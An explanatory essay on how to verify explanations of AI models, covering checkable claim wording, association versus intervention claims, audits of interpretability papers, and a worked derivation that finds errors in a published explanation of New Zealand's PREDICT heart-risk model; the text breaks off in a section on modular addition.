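# How to verify an explanation of an AI model: derivation, computation, ablation and testing, and who accepts which evidence

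## What it means to verify an explanation

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so an engineer can have every number in a model and still be unable to say why one loan applicant got a low score and another a high one. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, studies the quantities a model computes between input and output.

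An explanation of a model consists of one or more claims about what the model or some part of it does. Verifying the explanation means finding out whether those claims are true of the model, using a method that could have shown them to be false. A false claim can still be convincing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they match the model's mechanism, and that this rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

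Researchers have no settled way to verify an explanation of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, noted that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed experiments instead, including one in which people receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Nine years later, practice has improved only a little. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model. These percentages are approximate, since the team agreed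 with the language model on 88% of the 25 answers it checked by hand. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

### The parts of a model

Any of these models can be drawn as a graph of operations. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, use this picture for everything from simple statistics to neural networks. Each node in the graph either holds an input or performs an operation, and each edge carries a value from one node to the next. There are no loops, so anyone can compute the output by working through the nodes in order. Many edges have a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along the edge. The value that a node produces for a particular input is its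 activation. Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the activations change with every input. In symbols, the activation of node v is

a_v = φ_v({(a_u, w_uv)}),

where u runs over the nodes that feed into v, w_uv is the weight on the edge between them, and φ_v is whatever operation v performs. In a linear regression the operation is a weighted sum. In a decision tree it is a yes-or-no test. In a neural network it is usually a weighted sum followed by some simple function that bends the result, because a stack of plain weighted sums would collapse into one big weighted sum.

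A common bending function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The formula is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), so ReLU(7) = 7 and ReLU(−7) = 0.

A toy network small enough to write on one line has all of these parts. It takes a person's age, between 30 and 70, and returns a risk score:

score = 0.02·ReLU(age − 50) + 0.02·ReLU(50 − age).

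The graph has four nodes: the input, two ReLU nodes and the output. One ReLU node receives the age with weight 1 and subtracts 50. The other receives it with weight −1 and adds 50. Each feeds the output with weight 0.02. For a person of 60, the two activations are 10 and 0, and the score is 0.02·10 + 0.02·0 = 0.2. The weights are invented, not learned from training data.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are much larger graphs with an architecture called the transformer. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Two kinds of component change these lists. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give to the others and adds in a mixture of their contents. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works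 on each position separately, using the same arithmetic as the toy network, a weighted sum followed by a bend. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If we ignore some rescaling steps, as Barez and colleagues do, the stream after any layer is the starting representation of the text plus everything the heads and blocks have added so far, so we can ask what a single component contributed.

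A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B, and the model predicts C next. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses that information to find C. Someone who says that these two heads implement the repetition is making a claim about a circuit.

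*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into a contribution for each input feature. For example, part of an applicant's score might be assigned to income and part to existing debts. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 people had used scores of this kind. These scores are easy to over-interpret, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference set of inputs, and their results describe causes only under assumptions that users rarely state.

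### Claims, evidence and audiences

Most definitions of explanation rely on the word "understandable" but usually leave out who has to understand. This is the main complaint of Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. A regression formula with its coefficients may be a good explanation for a statistician, but a patient who wants to know why his risk of heart disease is high, so that he can change how he lives, gets very little from it unless a doctor interprets it.

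Their later definitions incorporate this. An explanation of a model is a representation of the model in some language, which can include charts and equations, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is explainable if there is an accurate representation of it that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose. The purpose affects how strict one has to be. Merry and colleagues suggested in 2021 that an explanation based on a simplified substitute for the model might be enough for generating research ideas, which somebody will test by other means, but might not be enough for proving to a regulator that a model does not discriminate.

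Verification is relative to an audience too. On the account that Merry and colleagues give in 2025, a claim about a model is verifiable if there is a method for determining whether the claim is accurate, and the intended audience accepts that method as "epistemically adequate", which is to say good enough as a way of finding out. They list four kinds of method:

- mathematical derivation, which proves the claim from accepted starting points, such as the model's own equations;
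- empirical testing, which compares a prediction with what the model does in an experiment;
- logical inference, which deduces the claim from premises already established;
- computational verification, in which an algorithm confirms that the model has a stated property.

The list covers derivation and experiment at some length but gives the other two a line each. The categories can also overlap, since a program may confirm a property by carrying out a long derivation.

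On this definition, the audience decides which methods count, but not whether the claim is true. A correct claim about a circuit may be verifiable for engineers who can follow the experiment but not for a judge who has no reason to trust experiments of that type. That seems right as a description of how people behave. One worry is that an audience may accept a bad method, as when a group of users is content with a colourful heat map. Merry and colleagues answer by comparing verification to scientific peer review, which they hold stays sound even though communities apply different standards. The wording of the definition also gives some protection, because a method that could never reject a claim does not determine whether the claim is accurate, however much people like it.

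Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *The Strange Science*, leave the audience out. They treat faithfulness as how well an explanation fits a model, and argue that this is a well-defined quantity. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things present in it, trace causes through its mechanism, and are falsifiable. This account and the audience-based one conflict less than they might seem to, since the first concerns what makes an explanation fit well and the second concerns what entitles somebody to believe it. But the audience-based definition would be better if it explicitly required falsifiability.

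### Splitting the claim from the evidence

Merry and colleagues divide every explanation into a hypothesis about what a component does and the evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. In their drug analogy, the hypothesis is that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and the evidence consists of clinical trials, physiological measurements and studies of how the drug moves through the body. The same explanation can serve both a patient, who can understand the hypothesis without following the evidence, and a pharmacologist, who can check the evidence without anyone having to simplify it.

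Their example for a model is the claim that a certain part of the graph produces a U-shaped risk curve over age. They support it with a derivation showing that the part computes a quadratic formula, and with an experiment in which removing the part makes the curvature disappear. A similar claim about the toy network is that the score is lowest at 50 and rises equally on both sides. So far, this is a hypothesis without evidence. The score of 0.2 for a person of 60 barely supports it, because countless different curves pass through that point.

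An explanation must also cover how the parts of a model combine, and that claim needs its own evidence. Suppose someone has shown that one part of a model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. The model might add the two factors or multiply them, and the results for an old patient with high blood pressure would be quite different. Even in the toy network, a correct description of each ReLU node does not establish what the output node does with their values.

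### Why an attribution score is not yet an explanation

Merry and colleagues decline to call attribution scores and attention patterns explanations, because these do not by themselves form a hypothesis about how a model behaves. In the toy network, for example, an attribution method applied to the person of 60 divides the score of 0.2 among the inputs. Age is the only input, so it receives the whole score (taking a score of zero as the baseline). This is correct, but the method would give the same result for a network that computed 0.02·(age − 50) at every age, where the score keeps falling as people get younger. The attribution is therefore consistent with both the claim about the toy network and a rival claim that contradicts it.

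The same gap exists in large models. A saliency map, which marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive, can show that a region of a picture mattered but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not how the model represents those pixels or uses them across its layers. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) discuss critics who go further and think the word "explanation" is largely misplaced in this field, because the outputs of its methods look nothing like the statements that make up a scientific explanation. Boge and Mosig themselves think the outputs can still contribute to scientific understanding, provided that researchers embed them in a research process and make them, or the explanations they lead to, testable.

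The statement "income contributed 0.3 to this score" can itself be true or false, so the line between a hypothesis and its evidence is thin. For a linear regression, Merry and colleagues accept "this feature contributes so much per unit change" as a hypothesis, with the coefficient as its evidence. But a regression coefficient describes what the feature does for every input, while an attribution score describes one prediction, so somebody still has to say what general behaviour the score is supposed to be evidence for. The score can then be good evidence, and even enough to reject a model outright, for instance when the scores show that training has made the output depend on features that ought to be irrelevant.

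### True of the model, wrong about the world

The evidence in an explanation concerns only whether the claim is true of the model. Merry and colleagues write, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." The claim about the toy network is about a score, and it could be correct even if no disease were rarest at 50. An explanation represents a model and the model represents some data, and errors can enter at either step. Separating these steps is useful because an accurate explanation is one way people discover that a model is inaccurate.

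Boge and Mosig make a related distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and they show that some methods do neither in full. Particle physicists trained a neural network to tell signal from background in collision data, then statistically removed certain physical quantities from the data. The network's performance collapsed. This result is evidence about which information the network had been using, but not about how it stored that information or computed with it.

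Verifying an explanation raises two separate questions. The first is what a given kind of check establishes. It may show that the claim holds for every input, that it held for the inputs somebody tried, or only that some part of the model matters. The second is who accepts that kind of check as good enough. Researchers, outside safety reviewers, regulators, doctors and the people affected by a model's outputs differ in what they can follow and in what they stand to lose from a mistake. Merry and colleagues wrote their full-length example, an explanation of a cardiovascular risk model in clinical use in New Zealand, for academics with experience of predictive models. Its evidence may be sound and still not be what a patient, or the patient's doctor, would ask for.

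## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Suppose a researcher reports that one attention head in a language model "detects names." Nobody can check this claim yet, because "detects" might mean that the head puts most of its attention on names, that its output changes when a name is present, or that it copies names into the model's answer. The researcher also hasn't said which texts the claim covers, how often the head has to get it right, or what would count against the claim.

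Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim about how a model works needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. In more detail, a checkable claim must specify the part of the model, the set of inputs the claim covers (its declared domain), the quantity measured, the tolerance, and the result that would refute it.

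### The five things to fix

The part of the model that a claim is about is usually the easiest thing to specify. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so "head 10.7" means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.

That same head shows why the domain matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". Head 10.7 lowered the score of the correct name, so they called it a negative name mover. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, then ran the head on a broad sample of web text. They found that when earlier layers are about to repeat a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. This is its main role in that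 text, and it has little to do with names. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. The first description fits the sentences Wang and colleagues used, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to ordinary text.

A narrow domain can also make two different claims look the same. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors and one that responds to men would behave identically on that data, although only the first would suggest that a translation model picks grammatical gender by profession.

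Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a larger version of GPT-2, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", and turned each into a formal claim. The claim is that, for every string in a stated test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the string fits the description. It is false if the neuron fails to activate on a string that fits or activates on one that doesn't. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that the original method had scored highly. The neurons activated on only 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only half of the strings that activated them fit. One neuron, described as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, did not activate on Stephen Hawking's name.

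The tolerance is the largest error at which the claim still counts as correct. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer. One required the average divergence between the model's outputs and those the explanation specified to stay below 0.0001, and the measured divergence was 1.74 times that limit. Without the threshold, McCann could easily have reported this as a close match. But McCann acknowledges that the other three tests could not fail on the original model, because the "explanation" was that model with its parts labelled, so meeting their thresholds was no evidence for the explanation, however strict the numbers.

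Deciding in advance which result would refute the claim is the hardest of the five to do honestly. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then asked whether the computation that produces a model's later explanation of its answer draws on the hint. In one model, a pattern in the activations predicted the hint very well (R² of 0.95), and editing that pattern had a bigger effect than a random edit of matched geometry. Many researchers would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh had already decided to compare the effect with that of a pattern fitted to scrambled hint labels. The scrambled-label pattern reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. Under the same rules, this meant only that the claim was "not established", since the model might use the hint in a way that nobody tested.

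### Rewriting "this head detects names"

Wang and colleagues supply most of what the vague claim needs. They found three heads in GPT-2 small, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that seem to move the right name into the answer. A checkable claim about one of them might read:

> When head 9.9 of GPT-2 small attends to a person's name in sentences built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, it raises that name's score as the next word. In at least 90% of 1,000 samples, the name will be among the five words the head promotes most. The claim is false if the share is lower, or if an average head reaches the same share.

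Wang and colleagues call this measure a copy score. They take the model's internal representation of a name after the first layer's MLP block, multiply it by the fixed matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to something, and convert the result into scores for every possible next token. All three heads had copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They would therefore pass the 90% threshold, which is invented for illustration.

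The rewritten claim doesn't cover where the head attends in practice, because the copy score simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name. That needs a separate claim with its own number (on average, the three heads gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.59). The test also used only names, so a head that copied every word it attended to would also pass. Keeping the word "names" in the claim requires testing other words and stating how low their scores must be, which is worth doing given what happened with head 10.7.

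### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Claims about models also differ in how much they assert about causes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort these claims with a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let h stand for the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

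A claim of **association** is that a layer's activations h and refusal y are statistically dependent, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). To test it, a researcher records the activations on many prompts and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict refusal from them. If the probe works, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might have detected something else, such as a violent topic, that affects both the activations and the decision to refuse.

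A claim of **intervention** is that changing h changes y. To test it, the researcher replaces the activations with a fixed value h̃, runs the rest of the model, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). It also doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might have the same effect. Even if adding a pattern to the model's activations makes refusal more likely, the model may not normally use that pattern.

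A **counterfactual** claim is about a single case. For example, it might specify what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak worked. In symbols, this means finding an h̃ for which y_{h←h̃}(x₀) is a refusal. The result applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a further model of how the parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. The top level, counterfactual claims, may be easier to reach for AI models than for medicine. Anyone with access to a model's internals can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a placebo instead. The difficulty is mostly in specifying what else should stay fixed when that activation changes, and Joshi and colleagues leave open the question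 of when such reruns are true counterfactuals.

Even within the intervention level, quite different claims are easy to confuse. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined a group of heads that the model Qwen needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them hurt performance, and restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This shows that the head matters, but not that it carries the instruction "add". When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. A control patch from a prompt asking for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head seems to carry general context rather than the operation.

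### How often wording outruns method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how common such overstatement is. They gave each claim two levels. The method level depended on the experiment: 1 for probing, 2 for patching or ablation, and 3 for tests of necessity or uniqueness. The claim level depended mainly on the wording: 1 for "correlates with" and "predicts", 2 for "mediates" and "causally affects", and 3 for "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit". A claim had a gap if its claim level was higher than its method level.

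Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 41.1% had a gap of one level and 12.4% had a gap of two, for a total of 53.5% (95% interval 44 to 63%). A typical one-level gap is a patching experiment written up as the discovery of "the circuit". A typical two-level gap is a successful probe reported as showing that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so tight word limits in abstracts do not explain the gaps.

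These figures are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and oversaw a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus, then coded every claim from a fixed prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.66 on the method level and 0.56 on the claim level, which is below the team's preset standard of 0.6. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models, and Opus's share fell from 53.5% in the main coding to 41.9% in this one. Even closer agreement would have been weak evidence that the coding was right, because the models learned from much of the same literature and may reproduce its habits.

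The coding rules also raise the figure. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and if a paper wrote "the circuit", a later caveat that there might be others didn't count. When the team excused 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrasing, the rate dropped to 47.0%. The team is inconsistent about "encodes", its most important verb. The codebook puts it at level 3, but the team's checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. By that standard, a probe reported as showing that a model "encodes" something has no gap. Still, every model found a gap in at least a third of the claims, so the problem is probably real, though "roughly half" is not a reliable figure.

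### Assumptions that papers leave out

Besides matching its wording to the method, a causal claim needs to state the conditions under which the method works. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. For example, someone who patches an activation and credits the change in output to a particular pathway assumes that the patch did not activate another pathway that is normally inactive. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten well-known interpretability papers to check whether they also state their assumptions.

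| What Lin and Liu coded | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none |
| Falsifiability | 0 with a test, 3 with a sensitivity analysis only, 7 with neither |
| A validation score standing in for the assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

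Lin and Liu complain mainly about the case in the last row, where a paper reports that a circuit closely reproduces the model's behaviour and readers take the high score as proof that the circuit is the cause. They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors should also give a test or a result that would refute it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

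The audit is weaker evidence than the table suggests. One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu hand-picked. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract cannot show whether the main text has such a section. They also disagreed a good deal about what counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu also judge at least one paper too harshly. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never engaged with parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads, report backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed, and say that their circuit fails the hardest of their own tests, which is hard to reconcile with a code of "no" for falsifiability. The recommendation still holds however many papers omit their assumptions, because a reader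 can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

### Explaining every part without explaining the whole

Merry and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coverage, because a claim about how parts combine needs its own evidence. An explanation has structural coverage if every node in the model's graph has a verified claim that accounts for it. It has compositional coverage if every place where parts meet has a verified claim describing how they combine.

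Their test case is a regression with 10,000 features:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀.

Structural coverage is trivial here, because each coefficient βᵢ accounts for its own feature. To explain how the features combine, one could say that all 10,000 contributions add up. Anyone can check that this is true, but it tells most people only that the model is linear, which they already knew. The alternative is to group the features in stages, with age, sex and ethnicity forming a demographic risk, blood pressure and cholesterol forming another group, and so on until a few groups make up the whole model. That works if the features fall into meaningful groups. Features generated automatically by software may not, and then every coefficient has an explanation but the model as a whole has none that a person could use.

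The one-line claim about addition satisfies the formal definition of compositional coverage, as Merry and colleagues concede, but they reject it because it would mean nothing to its audience. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of understanding, not verification. It would be clearer to keep the two separate, since more evidence can't make a true but useless claim useful.

They also warn against reporting that some percentage of a model is explained, because it is hard to know beforehand which percentage matters. McDougall and colleagues offer a careful figure of this type for head 10.7. Keeping only the outputs that their account describes preserved 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, and keeping only the attention it describes preserved 95.2%. Applying both restrictions preserved 76.9%, which could not be inferred from either number alone. This is a good result,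 but it covers only one of the model's 144 heads.

### The case against strict wording

Some researchers will find this premature. Exploratory work starts from hunches, and a person who must declare a domain and a tolerance before saying anything may never notice what is interesting about an attention head. Some also complain that critics mistake convention for error, since people in the field often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found".

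Joshi and colleagues grant much of this, and their study includes the best example. One anonymized paper describes its authors as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a model had learned. The paper used ablation and an analysis of the weights, and under the coding rules its wording is one or two levels stronger than those methods support. But several groups have independently replicated the findings, the mathematical setting is tightly constrained, and the account makes specific predictions that could have failed. So a gap between wording and methods is not a sign that a result is wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat their gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They also say that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration. Lin and Liu likewise exempt papers that make no causal claims, and they worry that a required section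 on assumptions could become boilerplate.

The objection is right about early work, where researchers can easily label a hunch as a hunch. It is less convincing once a claim reaches people outside the research community. Specialists may know that "the circuit" is shorthand, but a policy-maker who reads only the abstract probably doesn't. The pilot study was designed to measure this kind of misunderstanding.

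## Checking a claim by derivation

A derivation uses a model's equations to work out what one part of the model computes. The analyst first isolates the part and lists its inputs and output. They then substitute the formula for each operation into the next until a single formula links the inputs to the output. Finally, they use this formula to work out whatever the claim is about, such as where the output is lowest, and compare the result with the claim as stated.

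In the toy network, the part is the whole graph, and substitution has already produced the formula 0.02·ReLU(age − 50) + 0.02·ReLU(50 − age). At 50 or above, the second ReLU gives zero and the first gives age − 50, so the score is 0.02·(age − 50). Below 50 the first gives zero and the score is 0.02·(50 − age). Both cases fit one expression:

score = 0.02·|age − 50|.

This is zero at 50 and positive everywhere else. A person d years above or below 50 gets 0.02·d. So the claim that the score is lowest at 50 and rises equally on both sides is correct.

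Running the network on every whole age from 30 to 70 would give 41 results that agree with the claim, but it would miss a spike between, say, 61 and 62. The derivation rules out such a spike because its two cases cover every age, and the algebra in each case holds for all the ages in it. The derivation assumes that the software runs the written equations. Computers also round numbers, so the two sides might differ slightly, and the claim needs a tolerance for that.

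### A heart-risk model used in New Zealand

PREDICT estimates a person's risk of a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event over the next five years. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues fitted it to the records of 401,752 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74, with separate equations for women and men (*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, 2018). Merry and colleagues explain PREDICT in their full-length example, and nearly all their evidence for the explanation comes from derivation.

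The model starts by adding up a person's risk factors:

η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each β is a coefficient. For a yes-or-no factor such as diabetes, x is 1 or 0. For age, blood pressure, cholesterol and neighbourhood deprivation, x is the distance from the average in the study, which for age is 56.14 years in women and 51.80 in men. Three further terms multiply two factors together, and one of these combines age with diabetes. The model then converts the total into a risk:

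risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η).

S₀, the probability that a person whose η is zero goes five years without an event, is 0.98317 for women and 0.97476 for men. Pylypchuk and colleagues work through the case of a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes who used to smoke and takes blood pressure drugs. Her terms add up to 1.1277. Since exp(1.1277) is 3.088, her risk is 1 − 0.98317^3.088, or 5.11%.

The hazard is the rate at which events occur, at a given moment, among people who have not yet had one. The model makes it proportional to exp(η), so raising a factor by one unit, which adds its coefficient β to η, multiplies the hazard by exp(β). This multiplier is called the hazard ratio. For women, the age coefficient is 0.0756 and exp(0.0756) is 1.079, so each extra year of age raises the hazard by about 8% in a woman with average blood pressure and no diabetes. A hazard ratio is close to a ratio of risks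 only when the risks are small. For example, doubling the hazard raises a 1% risk to 1.99%, but raises a 20% risk to only 36%.

Diabetes is more complicated because its effect depends on age. Collecting the two terms that contain it gives

hazard ratio = exp(β_D + β_AD·(age − mean age)),

where β_D is the coefficient for diabetes and β_AD the one for diabetes combined with age. In the equation for women, these are 0.5448 and −0.02225. At age 40 the exponent is 0.5448 + 0.02225·16.14 = 0.904, and exp(0.904) is 2.47. Merry and colleagues print both coefficients correctly, apart from some loose rounding, but give the hazard ratio as 2.04. Their other figures are wrong too.

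| Hazard ratio for diabetes | Women, as printed | Women, recomputed | Men, as printed | Men, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | 2.04 | 2.47 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| Age 55 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| Age 70 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

The mismatch in the middle row arises because Merry and colleagues call 55 the mean age, though it isn't the mean for either sex, and print the ratios for the true means. The same mistake can't explain the other rows. Between ages 40 and 70, the formula reduces the women's ratio by a factor of exp(30·0.02225), or 1.95, whatever the mean is, but the printed ratios fall by a factor of only 1.43.

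The explanation's claim that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at 40 and raises it by about 40% at 70 is therefore false. The effect does fade with age, but about twice as steeply on the logarithmic scale as the explanation implies. The error matters little for an individual at low risk. For a 40-year-old European woman who has never smoked, takes none of the listed drugs and is average in everything else, the equation gives a five-year risk of 0.5% without diabetes and 1.2% with it, whereas the printed ratio would imply 1.0% with it. The error matters more to someone who wants to know whether diabetes is a major risk factor in the model for younger patients.

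### Other errors in the same explanation

Merry and colleagues say that ex-smokers keep 15–25% extra risk compared with people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios they give a few lines later, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, mean an extra risk of 8–9%. They also say that risk increases by about 40% from the least to the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, but four steps of the deprivation coefficient come to 37% for men and 54% for women. As evidence that the demographic factors act independently, they state that every coefficient is significant at p < 0.001, although they had already noted that family history is not statistically significant in women. They print the men's cholesterol coefficient as 0.131 when the original is 0.128, though the hazard ratio rounds to 1.14 either way.

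An error in the overall equation has a larger effect. Merry and colleagues enter deprivation as a raw number from 1 to 5, but S₀ is correct only if the average is subtracted first. For the 55-year-old woman above, omitting this step raises the calculated risk from 5.1% to 7.0%. Their equation contains an intercept that could cancel the difference, but they give no value for it and the published model has none. They do subtract an average in the passage on deprivation alone.

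Merry and colleagues also make a mistake in combining the parts. One of the model's terms reduces the effect of blood pressure in people who take drugs for it. They include this term in both their account of blood pressure and their account of the drugs. Either choice would be fine by itself, so checking the accounts one at a time would reveal nothing wrong with this term. But they also claim that the groups containing these two accounts add up to η, and that sum counts the term twice. For a woman on the drugs with a systolic pressure of 180, the hazard comes out 20% too low.

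Derivation can check only part of the explanation. It can show that, in the model, women who take blood pressure drugs have a 40% higher hazard at average blood pressure, because exp(0.3399) = 1.40. Merry and colleagues add that this reflects "confounding by indication", meaning that doctors prescribe the drugs to people who were already at higher risk. That is very plausible, but derivation can't confirm it, because it is a claim about doctors and patients, and the coefficient would be the same if the drugs did harm.

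### Whether the derivation concerns the right equation

Merry and colleagues say that New Zealand's national standard implements PREDICT. The standard they cite, the Ministry of Health's *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2019), states that its equations for the general population include body mass index, so they differ from those Pylypchuk and colleagues published. The explanation therefore describes a model that is closely related, but not identical, to the one the standard prescribes.

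The current edition, Health New Zealand's *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment Data Standard* (2025), lists the coefficients. They give a hazard ratio for diabetes of 2.23 in women and 1.74 in men at age 40, and 1.26 and 1.20 at age 70, so the figures in the explanation don't fit this version either. Health New Zealand also provides separate equations for people with diabetes, which it considers more accurate when the extra test results they need are available. Everyone those equations cover has diabetes, so they contain no diabetes coefficient.

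Software adds rules that are not in the coefficients. The standard requires calculators to use an age of 80 for anyone older, so the claim that each year of age adds risk holds only up to age 80. Calculators must also show any risk below 1% as 1% and round the rest to whole numbers. All three risks worked out above for the 40-year-old woman would appear as 1% on a doctor's screen.

### What the errors say about published derivations

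Perplexity, an AI search assistant, drafted the explanation of PREDICT after about two minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of processing. Merry and colleagues spent roughly two hours refining the draft and report that they checked every claim by hand against the original papers. The appendix still has a placeholder where it should give the number of hours the close review took.

They defend this workflow by saying that it doesn't matter who or what produces an explanation as long as people verify it. That is right in principle, but nobody seems to have done the calculations here, even though showing a formula, its coefficients and a result side by side suggests that somebody did. The errors in the diabetes ratios at 40 and 70 could be caught only by recalculating them, because Pylypchuk and colleagues don't print those ratios in the original paper. A short program that recalculates each printed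 number from the coefficients would have quickly found most of the errors.

Merry and colleagues go further and argue that their readers are verifying the explanation, so readers' acceptance is evidence that the method works. The errors weaken this argument, because a reader can accept a derivation without repeating it. They also show a strength of derivation, since anyone with a calculator and the published coefficients can find them and prove that they are mistakes. Most explanations of AI models can't be checked this way.

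Repeating a calculation on a few cases can miss errors, and the national standard contains an example. To help software suppliers, Health New Zealand works through the risk of an 82-year-old man step by step. One line gives the coefficient for a body mass index of 40 or more as 0.799261, but the main table gives 0.3799261. The man's index is 23, so the calculation multiplies the wrong coefficient by zero and the total is still right. For a man with an index of 41, the misprint would raise the hazard by about half.

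### Modular addition: finding the formula first

PREDICT's equations were public before anyone tried to explain them. With a trained neural network, the analyst has the weights but must discover a simple formula in them. In the best-known success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is addition modulo 113, and it works like a clock face, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

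According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns addition into rotation. A modulus of 5 is enough to show how. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart, so that 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. For each number, store the cosine and sine of its angle. To add a = 3 and b = 4, combine the stored values with two school identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

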